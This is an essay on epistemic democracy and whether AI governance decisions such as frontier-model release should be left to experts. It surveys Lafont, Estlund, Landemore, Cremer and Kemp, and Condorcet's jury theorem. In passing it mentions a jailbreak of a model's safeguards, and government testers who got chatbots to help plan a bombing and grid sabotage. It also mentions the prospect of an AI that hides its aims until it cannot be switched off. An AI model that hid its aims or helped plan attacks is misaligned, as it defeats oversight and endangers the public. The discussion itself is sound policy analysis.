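# Epistemic arguments for democracy and against expert shortcuts in AI governance

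## Experts, the public and the claim that inclusion improves decisions

Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified at least partly because it tends to reach good or correct decisions. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) Other defences of democracy start from fairness, equality or the right of a people to govern itself. Epistemic democrats add that a political community gets more things right when many people vote, argue and report what they know. This claim has a long history in political philosophy and is now applied to artificial intelligence. A few companies and government agencies decide how to handle many of the risks of AI, and some people defend that arrangement by arguing that the subject is too technical and too urgent for the public to deliberate on. Epistemic democrats reply that leaving the public out makes the decisions worse.

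### A model that may help attackers

A typical decision of this sort is whether to release an AI model that may help attackers break into computer systems. Anthropic faced this decision in April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large firms, and to roughly 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reported that the model had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by 22 May.

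On 9 June Anthropic widened access by releasing Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking and questions about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

Three days later the federal government used export control law to bar foreigners from using Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called chaotic. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials apparently acted on a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards), and had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

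### Technocracy, epistocracy and the expert shortcut

Technocracy is decision-making by people who hold power because of their technical expertise. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a technocratic approach to releasing new AI models, which was to vet them "just like an FDA drug", as Just Security reported. (The FDA is the US agency that reviews medicines before companies may sell them.) President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 did not go that far. It does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. But it directs the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US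 AI policy toward national security*. Setting that threshold is a technocratic decision even if no licence is required.

Epistocracy is a system that gives more political power to people it counts as more knowledgeable. A referendum on pausing AI development would be epistocratic if it gave three votes to anyone who had passed an exam in machine learning and one vote to everyone else. Technocracy differs in that it can hand particular decisions to specialists while leaving every citizen with an equal vote.

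An expert shortcut settles a public question by expert or executive decision, without the public deliberation it would otherwise get. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before deciding. The June ban on Fable 5 was a shortcut, and so was the framework for covered frontier models that the administration reportedly finalised in early August and declined to make public (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

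The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has done the most to make "shortcut" a term of criticism. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont accepts delegation as such but objects to any arrangement that bypasses political deliberation among citizens and expects them to defer blindly. A citizen defers blindly if she has no reason to think that the decision-maker will decide as she would if she had the relevant information. Someone who knows nothing about cybersecurity can therefore defer to a security agency without doing so blindly if she has such a reason, but the agency's expertise alone is not enough.

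### Better decisions and the right to a say

People who want the public involved in AI decisions may be making the epistemic claim that inclusion leads to better decisions. They may instead be making the procedural claim that people have a right to a say, whether or not it improves the decisions.

Much popular writing on AI makes the procedural claim. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, argues that people who depend on schools, employers and public agencies "deserve a voice" as those institutions decide where AI belongs. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to decide which harms the world should accept in return for AI's benefits. Austin adds that financial and political incentives push everyone involved towards acceleration. This second objection concerns the quality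 of the decisions, and it would still apply if Altman had been elected.

Philosophers have justified the right to a say in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* collects the main ones. The argument from liberty is that laws and institutions shape everybody's life, so people govern themselves only if they have an equal voice in shaping them. On this view, self-government includes a limited right to get things wrong. The argument from equality is that people disagree about how to run their common affairs, and an equal say is the way to respect each person's view. Lafont's own reason is that political decisions coerce people, and those who impose a policy owe a justification to everyone who must live under it, including people whose views they think plainly mistaken. The philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund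 (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from being correct to having authority the expert/boss fallacy.

The two claims have to be challenged in different ways. Suppose someone compared a hundred release decisions and found that panels of security researchers had chosen well more often than assemblies of ordinary citizens. That result would count directly against the epistemic claim, at least for decisions of that type. It would not affect the procedural claim, because the right never depended on citizens being the better judges. Defeating the procedural claim requires a moral argument, for instance that no such right exists or that the danger is grave enough to override it.

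The imagined result would do more damage to ambitious versions of epistemic democracy than to modest ones. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, distinguish the view that democratic procedures outperform every alternative from the view that they only have to be good enough, given democracy's other virtues. Estlund holds a version of the more modest view, in which democracy must do better than a random choice and best among the arrangements that reasonable people could all accept. He grants that some group of experts might decide more accurately, but reasonable people will not agree on who belongs to the group.

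In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, Hannon sorts the positions by two questions. The first is whether democracy must make good decisions to be legitimate, and the second is whether it does make them. Epistemic democrats answer yes to both. Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second has a reason to favour epistocracy. Someone who answers no to the first is probably a proceduralist, whatever the evidence on the second.

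### The independent standard

Any claim that one group decides better than another needs a measure of "better". An independent standard measures whether a decision is right, regardless of how people made it. A criminal trial has such a standard because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and a jury can get this wrong even after a perfectly fair hearing. Hannon borrows a simpler case from the philosopher Fabienne Peter, in which a town has to decide whether to build a bridge and the only thing that matters is whether the bridge would be stable. The town's vote has no effect on the bridge's stability.

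The epistemic claim depends on a standard of correctness that is independent of the vote. If a decision were right simply because the majority took it, the majority could never err, experts could never do better or worse than the public, and inclusion could not improve decisions. Estlund and Landemore trace this requirement to the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who set out "an epistemic conception of democracy" in 1986. The first of three elements in his account of voting was an independent standard. The second was that a vote expresses a belief about which policy meets that standard, whereas other theories treat it as a bare preference. The third was an account of how people adjust their beliefs in response to what others believe.

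A standard can exist even when people disagree about what it requires. Critics ask how anyone could then tell whether a procedure tends to produce answers that meet the standard. One of Hannon's answers is calibration, which means testing the procedure on questions whose answers are fairly uncontroversial and extrapolating to the contentious ones.

### From Condorcet to Landemore

The idea that many people together may judge better than a few goes back at least to Aristotle, who compared a deliberating crowd to a feast to which many bring dishes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that, under certain conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as more people vote.

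John Stuart Mill argued in the mid-nineteenth century that open argument lets people exchange error for truth, and that a wide franchise forces rulers to consider the interests of more of their subjects. He also wanted citizens with more formal education to have extra votes, which makes him part of the history of epistocracy too. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, argued in 1927 that experts may know best how to solve a problem but still need the public to tell them where it is, just as the person wearing a shoe knows that it pinches and where.

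Estlund asks why anyone should prefer an election to a coin toss. A coin toss is perfectly fair, because nobody has more influence over the result than anyone else, and it costs much less than a campaign. If fairness were democracy's only merit, a coin toss would do just as well. Hardly anyone can accept that, so Estlund infers that people expect a vote to bring at least some intelligence to the decision.

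Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, makes the more ambitious argument that inclusive groups should outperform experts because of their cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems, search for solutions and make predictions. This differs from demographic diversity. Two engineers of different ages and nationalities may approach a problem in much the same way if they trained in the same laboratory. Two brothers may notice different things about the release of a new model if one tests networks by breaking into them and the other runs a hospital.

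A whole population cannot deliberate together, so many supporters of deliberation turn to mini-publics, which are groups of citizens who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers choose the members by stratified lottery, a random draw balanced so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. Mini-publics have usually had tens or hundreds of members (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) discuss them as a way to govern AI and justify the lottery on the grounds that the outcome has only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy when participants select themselves.

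In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help pace the development of the most advanced systems. One of their complaints is that the evaluators AI companies engage will judge models against risk thresholds that the companies themselves define.

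### Four kinds of question

Setting a risk threshold is only partly a technical matter. For example, deciding whether to release a model that may help attackers involves four kinds of questions.

Somebody has to forecast how much faster a criminal with a given AI model could get into a power company's network, whether the model's safeguards will hold once thousands of people try to get round them, and how soon other developers will offer the same abilities to anyone who asks. We can eventually check many such forecasts against events, so the independent standard is fairly clear even when the answer is a long way off.

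Identifying harms means working out who would get hurt, and how. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the possible results of misuse. A full list would also have to include potential victims such as a small clinic whose software nobody has updated for ten years, as well as the harms caused by caution. Anthropic warned in June that its safeguards would sometimes flag harmless requests, as PYMNTS noted, and the government's ban disrupted customers already using the model.

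Designing policy means choosing means to an end, and the options for AI models go beyond releasing or withholding them. Seger and colleagues describe a range from publishing every part of a model to keeping its existence secret, with staged release and vetted access in between. A measure should be judged by whether it achieves its purpose, which one can't always predict from reading it. For example, Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained system) to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case, but the weights leaked a week later.

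Two people could agree about every forecast, every harm and the likely effect of every policy, and still disagree about which risks are acceptable, such as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a regional blackout in exchange for better software. Seger and colleagues put acceptable risk thresholds among the hard normative questions, where answers differ with culture and with people's other values. Austin quotes Altman's own answer, that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency.

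It is less clear that an independent standard exists for questions of this last kind. Some critics of epistemic democracy deny that political decisions have morally correct answers at all. Estlund replies that he needs only a minimal sense of truth, which anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust already accepts. But this establishes only that some answers can be wrong, and doesn't explain how anyone would find the right level of risk.

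The four kinds of question are easy to miss when someone answers them all in a single phrase, as Anthropic did in June when it announced that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". Engineers can measure how often the safeguards fail under attack, but they cannot determine from that measurement how many failures are acceptable. That depends on who would suffer from the failures, what the alternatives to release were, and how much danger people should have to bear.

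## The case for expert shortcuts on AI and the case against them

People seldom argue outright that the public should have no say over AI. They make the case for expert shortcuts in pieces, in proposals for new agencies and in complaints about the pace of Congress. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI develops faster than legislatures and public consultations can respond.
2. Judging its risks takes technical knowledge that most citizens and legislators lack.
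3. Some of the relevant information would help attackers if anyone published it, so the public cannot deliberate on it.
4. Some mistakes would be irreversible, so nobody can count on correcting them afterwards.
5. A small group of experts would cope with these difficulties better than a process that includes the public.

Conclusion: experts or the executive should settle the most urgent questions about AI without waiting for public deliberation.

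The premise about speed has wide support. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on designing AI and institutions together, predicts that AI actors will operate much faster than human regulators can respond. Oliphant remarks in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (2026) that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on. On technical knowledge, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons say in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that nobody can adequately understand the risk of AI with the wrong values without a good grasp of computer science, decision theory and other demanding subjects.

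In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) tentatively proposes a new federal body that would be independent of the president, if the constitution allows it, "to reduce political pressures in this domain". The commission might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days, possibly with a classified version. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats without inviting the public comments that federal agencies normally have to invite before they make a rule. Sunstein would "probably" let courts review these orders. One reason he gives for having several commissioners instead of a single head is that a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives, which is also a reason epistemic democrats give for including the public.

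Karen Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, shares the sense of urgency. When government investigators posed as attackers, four leading chatbots helped them plan a bombing and the sabotage of the power grid, each plan taking less than 12 hours. Kornbluh wants Congress to write the companies' main duties into law and have technical and national security experts set standards by a deadline. Under a framework by Senator Mark Kelly, federal agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. This is closer to the delegation Lafont accepts than to a shortcut, because elected representatives would define the experts' task and citizens could sue to enforce the rules.

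The first four premises describe difficulties for public deliberation, but they don't show that experts would do better. So the argument depends heavily on the fifth, which some advocates of more expert control give reasons to doubt. Kornbluh complains that independent agencies were already suffering from industry capture and slow procedures, and that the government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year while the FDA spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a bill to license private verifiers for the most powerful models, on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet. An opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Liccardo points out that even developers cannot predict or explain everything their systems do. AI researchers are still the people most likely to invent better tests, but until they do,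 their advantage over a well-briefed outsider is smaller than the second premise suggests.

Fast decisions can also be bad. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* gives the example of China's COVID-tracking apps, which trapped millions of people in lockdowns through false positives and gave them no effective way to challenge the result. An expert commission answerable to courts would be better able to catch such an error, but only if it remained answerable to them in an emergency.

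### Whether democracy minimises existential risk

Porter and Gibbons give the most developed philosophical argument on this side. They define an existential catastrophe as one that would permanently destroy people's ability to act on a sense of justice and to pursue their own idea of a good life. Extinction would do that, and so would a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

Porter and Gibbons start from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing their place in it or their generation. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, including one person, one vote. Porter and Gibbons reply that people in this position would care a great deal about not inheriting a catastrophe. If some undemocratic system might prevent one more reliably, they would have a reason not to require democracy.

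We cannot wait for several existential catastrophes to compare how different governments handle them. The argument is therefore based on how well democracies make informed, rational and long-term decisions in general, and it cites three weaknesses. Voters are ignorant because learning about politics takes effort and a single vote changes almost nothing. They are irrational for a similar reason, and members of partisan groups may even lose friends if they moderate their beliefs. Elected politicians favour policies with quick, visible benefits because the people who will be harmed later by neglected problems cannot vote them out now.

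Porter and Gibbons then answer the epistemic democrats. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters judge independently and are right more than half the time. They think voters probably fall short of this on many important issues, and that the best policy is often missing from the ballot anyway. Large, diverse groups can beat small expert ones only if their members are competent enough, and Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters are. Some epistemic democrats say that uninformed voters can follow a party or commentator who knows more. Porter and Gibbons reply that voters who cannot judge the policies will also struggle to judge whom to follow.

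Porter and Gibbons conclude only that it is doubtful whether democracy always minimises existential risk, which is a weaker claim than a defender of expert shortcuts would want. They don't claim to know what would minimise it, and they grant that other considerations may still favour democracy. They propose "political experimentalism", which permits societies to try some undemocratic systems and see how they do. But the same doubt applies to a commission of AI experts. It is also hard to see how such an experiment could settle anything about existential risk, since nobody can observe an existential catastrophe and then try again.

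AI also fits their argument less well than asteroids or supervolcanoes do. They describe most existential risks as distant, improbable and complex. AI is complex, but Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. If he is right, the victims would include today's voters, who have every reason to care. So anyone who defends expert shortcuts because AI is moving so fast can't rely much on the argument that voters neglect the distant future, though the argument that voters are ignorant still applies.

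Porter and Gibbons consider six reforms that might make democracies take a longer view. They suspect that randomly selected legislative bodies would do most to counteract ignorance and irrationality, because members could hear from experts and deliberate at length. But they suggest that a body that screened out especially ignorant citizens might do better still. That would be a form of epistocracy, and its success would depend on excluding ignorant people without also excluding those who see the problem differently.

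### Three reasons for democratising risk

The best-known argument for the opposite view came from within the study of existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge when they criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021; republished in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, 2024). Cremer and Kemp object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which measures catastrophes by the loss of an immensely valuable, technologically advanced future. Under the approach's original definition of existential catastrophe, humanity would suffer one if it lived sustainably for a billion years without major new technology, just as it would if nuclear war wiped it out.

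Their case for democracy has three premises:

1. Avoiding extinction and shaping the long-term future is a project common to all of humanity, so anyone who excludes some people's views from it needs a compelling reason.
2. Inclusive, cognitively diverse groups reason more accurately than small and similar ones, in research as well as in policy.
3. Democratic control restrains extreme measures that a small group might adopt in the name of safety.

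The conclusion is that the field should admit a wider range of thinkers, and that its policy recommendations should go through deliberative assemblies and wait until ordinary citizens approve them.

Cremer and Kemp use AI as one example for the first premise. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but recommends research on building advanced AI safely over delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp attribute this recommendation either to an assumption that the technology is inevitable or to a desire for its potential benefits. Someone with different values could accept Ord's estimate of the danger and conclude that nobody should build advanced AI.

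Cremer and Kemp take almost all of their argument for the second premise from other work. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's result that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones, Landemore's extension of it to democracies, and, briefly, promising experiments with citizen deliberation. They state the result strongly, writing that accuracy gains from diversity "trump the gains from improving individual accuracy". If the result holds in Hong and Page's model but not for political decisions, the premise loses most of its support.

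The third premise would hold despite that failure, because it rests on people's interests. Suppose a laboratory's scientists forecast AI risks far better than the public does, and put the chance that their next system kills everyone at 5 per cent. They decide to go ahead because the benefits would be enormous if it doesn't. Citizens could accept the scientists' figure and still refuse to take the risk. Cremer and Kemp similarly say that voters are unlikely to tolerate a global catastrophic risk if they know that it could kill them.

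Cremer and Kemp worry at least as much about the measures governments might take against a risk. Governments have long used emergencies as an excuse to escape oversight, a habit Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it is still the basis for much of the country's surveillance. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the severity and size of the disaster. This may be partly because governments use more of their powers when a response is already failing.

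Another example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that technology may eventually make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless governments can watch and police everybody. Critics objected to this example because Bostrom had only explored what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and had discussed how despots could abuse such surveillance. The objection is fair to Bostrom, but a government might still adopt these measures without his caveats.

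Nuclear weapons are the paper's closest precedent for AI, but they fit its thesis poorly. The threat of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to impose unprecedented secrecy that was of doubtful value in stopping the weapons from spreading. Cremer and Kemp present this as a warning about emergency powers. But the United States held elections throughout, and voters prevented neither measure. Democracy can restrain an extreme measure only if citizens know about it and have some way to stop it. Neither condition holds for a framework that the government keeps secret, like the one for covered frontier models.

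### Famine, war and public caution

Cremer and Kemp support the third premise with evidence that even deeply imperfect democracies avert disasters. Democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition. They also make war less likely, and votes for women made violent conflict less likely still. Citizens are often more cautious than their governments. They show little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change.

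The economist Amartya Sen attributed the finding on famine to elections and a free press, which let the public punish a government that allows people to starve. This pressure works when a disaster is visible, has an obvious remedy and leaves voters alive to punish whoever ignored it. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a region's hospitals would meet those conditions fairly well, but an AI system that hid its aims until nobody could switch it off would not. Many everyday harms from AI, such as unfair decisions about jobs or benefits, probably resemble malnutrition more than famine, because they are spread across many people and get little news coverage.

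The evidence on war applies poorly to AI because it is strongest for pairs of democracies, which rarely fight each other, while the main AI rivalry is between the United States and China. Porter and Gibbons add that many scholars credit the peace and prosperity of democracies to their liberal institutions rather than to voting. They also note that outperforming today's authoritarian regimes does not show that democracy would outperform every possible alternative.

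Public caution does extend to AI. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 per cent of Americans said they want safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies. However, people can tell a pollster they want guardrails without accepting any trade-offs, and the figures don't show which guardrails they would choose or what they would give up for them.

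Caution can also be a mistake. Cremer and Kemp mention the common complaint that citizens are far too averse to the risks of genetically modified organisms and nuclear power, which they take as a sign that the public does care about catastrophe. But coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so wherever public fear of reactors kept coal plants running, more people died. The evidence that voters would restrain AI developers is stronger than the evidence that they would do so in the right places.

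### Neglected risks and unpopular research

Some of the sharpest replies to Cremer and Kemp came from effective altruists, members of a movement whose donors pay for much of the research on existential risk. They expected majorities to neglect unusual risks. They thought a global citizens' assembly given the money now spent on AI safety and on preventing engineered pandemics and nuclear war would spend much of it on something else. They also cited independent central banks as a case where limiting voters' influence seems to produce better results. Porter and Gibbons likewise say that most contemporary democracies do next to nothing to mitigate existential risk.

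Another objection was that a fund that required wide agreement would probably reject good research that most people thought foolish. This includes unlikely projects, which a donor might back ten at a time in the hope that one succeeds, and work on problems that everybody else has overlooked. The history of AI safety gives this objection some support. By Cremer and Kemp's own calculation, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, well before AI became an election issue.

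Defenders of the paper answered that it never proposed to replace experts with citizens. Many countries have held citizens' assemblies on climate change, and none was meant to do the work of climate scientists. The defenders added that democracy is a matter of degree, so a field can become more democratic without putting every grant to a vote.

The objection about funding seems right for research, but it has little bearing on policy. A foundation that funds an eccentric theory doesn't impose it on anyone, whereas a government that introduces mass surveillance or a company that releases a dangerous model exposes people to risks they never agreed to. The case for asking those people does not depend on how well they would choose research projects. Central banks are a harder case because they impose their decisions on everyone, but legislators have usually given them a goal, and AI policy has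 no agreed goal of that kind.

The critics also complained that the paper ignored how hard it is to give future generations a say. Voters' self-interest protects people who can vote but does little for people born in 2150, who would have no say in whether an assembly accepted a risk on their behalf.

### What has changed since 2021

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp argued with a small academic field about the advice it gave governments. Companies and governments now make the decisions themselves. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting society's risk thresholds, whereas elected representatives, regulators and experts set them for earlier safety-critical systems in the United States.

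The people asking for restraint have changed too. Cremer and Kemp complained that scholars of existential risk rarely asked how to stop a dangerous technology. Kornbluh reports that by November 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were proposing to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), leaders of AI companies have also called for a slowdown. Polls and an election campaign are now evidence against the critics who expected the public to ignore AI risk, although public concern does not show that voters would pay for the research.

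Much of the argument is now about how to combine expertise with democratic control. Baird wants a bipartisan commission to build consensus quickly, as commissions did after the Cold War and after 11 September. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, also want an expert agency, but they want Congress to create it by passing laws suited to AI. They compare the current approach to programmers' quick fixes to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. The government's use of export control law against Fable 5 fits their description, since that law was written for another purpose.

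Epistemic democrats have begun to use the premises about speed and expertise to argue against shortcuts. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that because AI spreads so fast, norms form by default if deliberation waits. It adds that because a few private firms hold most of the expertise, leaving oversight to experts lets those firms write their own rules. The possibility of irreversible mistakes can also count against shortcuts. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson warns that advanced AI could concentrate power to an unprecedented degree. If so, handing AI policy to a small group might itself be impossible to reverse.

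AI may also make deliberation faster. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) finds that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but does not show that they work reliably elsewhere. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes AI agents that would represent citizens and negotiate for them in real time, and raises the question of how such agents could stay legitimate when they act too fast for human oversight. But an agent that guesses what people would approve does not give them the chance to hear an argument and change their minds.

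### The premises in dispute

Epistemic democrats rely on these claims:

- Many judgments, combined by voting or averaging, can be more accurate than the judgments of a few better-informed people.
- Diverse groups outperform groups of the ablest individuals on problems like those in AI policy.
- Deliberation improves ordinary citizens' judgment, even on technical subjects.
- People affected by AI systems know about harms that experts miss.

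Defenders of expert shortcuts rely on these:

- Experts judge AI more accurately than the public does.
- Technical difficulty and dangerous information justify taking the whole decision away from the public, and not just the parts that require expertise or secrecy.
- Deliberation takes longer than the most urgent decisions can safely wait.

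## Voting and averaging: when many judgments beat a few better ones

Suppose five security experts and 1,001 citizens each judge whether an AI model's safeguards will hold after release. Each expert gets questions of this kind right 80 per cent of the time, and each citizen 55 per cent. If everyone judges independently and each group decides by majority, the experts will be right about 94 per cent of the time and the citizens about 99.9 per cent. These figures follow from Condorcet's jury theorem, which gives the simplest mathematical support for the claim that many judgments can beat a few better ones. The results also depend on assumptions that real experts and citizens both violate.

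### Condorcet's jury theorem

Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, list the assumptions:

1. Voters choose independently of one another.
2. They all have the same competence, p, which is the probability of judging the question correctly.
3. The group decides by simple majority.
4. There are exactly two options, and one of them is correct or better.
5. Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be the correct one.

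For an odd number of voters N, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of the probabilities of every result in which more than half of them are right:

P = Σ C(N, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ, for h from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here h is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N. For the five experts, the chance that exactly three are right is 0.205, the chance of four is 0.410, and the chance of all five is 0.328. These add up to 0.942.

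Shapley and Grofman explain in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that if p is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable with each added member and approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is exactly one half, size makes no difference. If p is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as the group grows.

When two voters join a group of odd size, they can change the result only if the margin was one vote and both join the losing side. With a one-vote margin, the chance that they turn a wrong majority into a right one is (1 − p)p², and the chance of the reverse is p(1 − p)². They are therefore more likely to correct an error than to cause one whenever p exceeds one half.

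| Group | Competence of each member | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 0.80 | 94% |
| 101 citizens | 0.55 | 84% |
| 101 citizens | 0.60 | 98% |
| 1,001 citizens | 0.55 | 99.9% |
| 1,001 citizens | 0.52 | 90% |
| 1,001 citizens | 0.48 | 10% |

Lowering competence from 0.52 to 0.48 turns a fairly reliable public into one that is nearly always wrong. Nobody can measure the public's competence on AI questions that precisely, so we cannot determine from the theorem alone which of these publics we have.

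The rows for 101 citizens show how a mini-public might do. A group of that size does worse than the five experts when its members' competence is 0.55, but it would do better than them if hearing evidence raised that competence to 0.60.

The theorem also extends to more than two options, which is useful because AI policy rarely offers only two. Voters choose by plurality, and each needs only to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. For example, there might be four ways to release a model, ranging from full publication to secrecy. If each of 1,001 independent citizens has a 31 per cent chance of choosing the best option and a 23 per cent chance of choosing each of the others, the best will win more than 99.9 per cent of the time, even though most citizens vote for something else.

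Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, argues in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the Optimum Number of Voters* that where the theorem's conditions realistically hold, having more than 100,000 people vote does no significant good, even in elections with very high stakes. So anyone who defends democracy by the theorem alone has no reason to prefer a vote of the whole population to a vote of a large random sample.

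Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters each have a 0.51 probability of being right, the majority will be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises of Condorcet's jury theorem. If the theorem applied directly to modern democracies, a referendum on any yes-or-no question of fact would be practically infallible.

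### Correlated error

The weakest premise is independence, which requires that learning one voter was wrong doesn't change the odds that the next one was. A secret ballot can stop voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent in this sense. Voters who have never met may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. When that shared material is misleading, they tend to be wrong together, and a majority vote does not cancel these correlated errors.

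Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a panel of economists. In late 2007, after the American housing market has started to fall, a government asks each economist separately whether a recession is coming. The economists cannot confer, but they all use the same theories to interpret the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. Consulting twice as many economists would mostly give the government more interpretations of the same misleading evidence.

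Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is to let competence vary from one problem to the next. They define a problem as the correct answer together with all the circumstances that influence more than one voter, such as shared evidence. Once we hold those circumstances fixed, we can reasonably treat the votes as independent, but we have to accept that on some problems the typical voter does worse than a coin toss.

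A problem is easy if voters are right about it more than half the time, and hard if they are right less than half the time. The original theorem implies that a very large group gets nearly every easy problem right and nearly every hard problem wrong. Its overall accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which voters are right exactly half the time. If 80 per cent of problems are easy and the rest are hard, accuracy approaches 80 per cent rather than 100 as more people vote.

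Dietrich and Spiekermann still conclude that larger groups do better than smaller ones, provided competence is more often high than low. More exactly, a competence of 0.6 has to be at least as common as one of 0.4, 0.7 at least as common as 0.3, and so on. They also show how a larger group can do worse when this condition fails. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with a competence of 0.49. A single voter is right 74 per cent of the time. A very large group gets all the misleading problems wrong, so it is right only half the time.

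This changes the comparison between the experts and the citizens. Suppose each expert is right 90 per cent of the time on seven questions out of eight, but only 10 per cent of the time on the eighth, because the evidence misleads almost everyone in the field. Each is still right 80 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of five is now right about 87 per cent of the time instead of 94, and adding more such experts could not raise this above 87.5 per cent.

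Now suppose the citizens are right 65 per cent of the time on two questions out of three and 35 per cent of the time on the third. Their average competence is still 0.55, but their majority is right only about 67 per cent of the time, so the experts do better. If the citizens' competence is instead 0.556 on 19 questions out of 20 and 0.444 on the twentieth, the average is again 0.55, but their majority is right about 95 per cent of the time, so the citizens do better. Average competence is therefore not enough to predict which group will do better. We also need to know how often shared influences push most of a group's members towards the wrong answer.

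Both sides in the AI debate have reason to worry about this. Experts on advanced models have often read the same papers and used the same benchmarks. Many work for the same few companies, which can also give them a shared financial interest in one answer. Five reviewers who relied on one company's test of its safeguards would all miss a jailbreak that the test didn't cover. Citizens may get most of what they know about AI from the same news stories, so they might all overestimate a danger that has just made headlines and overlook one that no journalist has written about.

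Citizens have more to lose from correlation because their advantage comes entirely from numbers. In a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter forms an independent judgment but has a fixed probability of adopting an opinion leader's view instead. If voters' own judgments are right 80 per cent of the time, a large public can still outvote a mistaken leader as long as each voter follows the leader less than 37.5 per cent of the time. If their judgments are right 55 per cent of the time, the limit is about 9 per cent. Above that limit, a large public is wrong whenever the leader is wrong. This may be acceptable if the leader is a good judge, but the public's vote then adds almost nothing to the leader's opinion.

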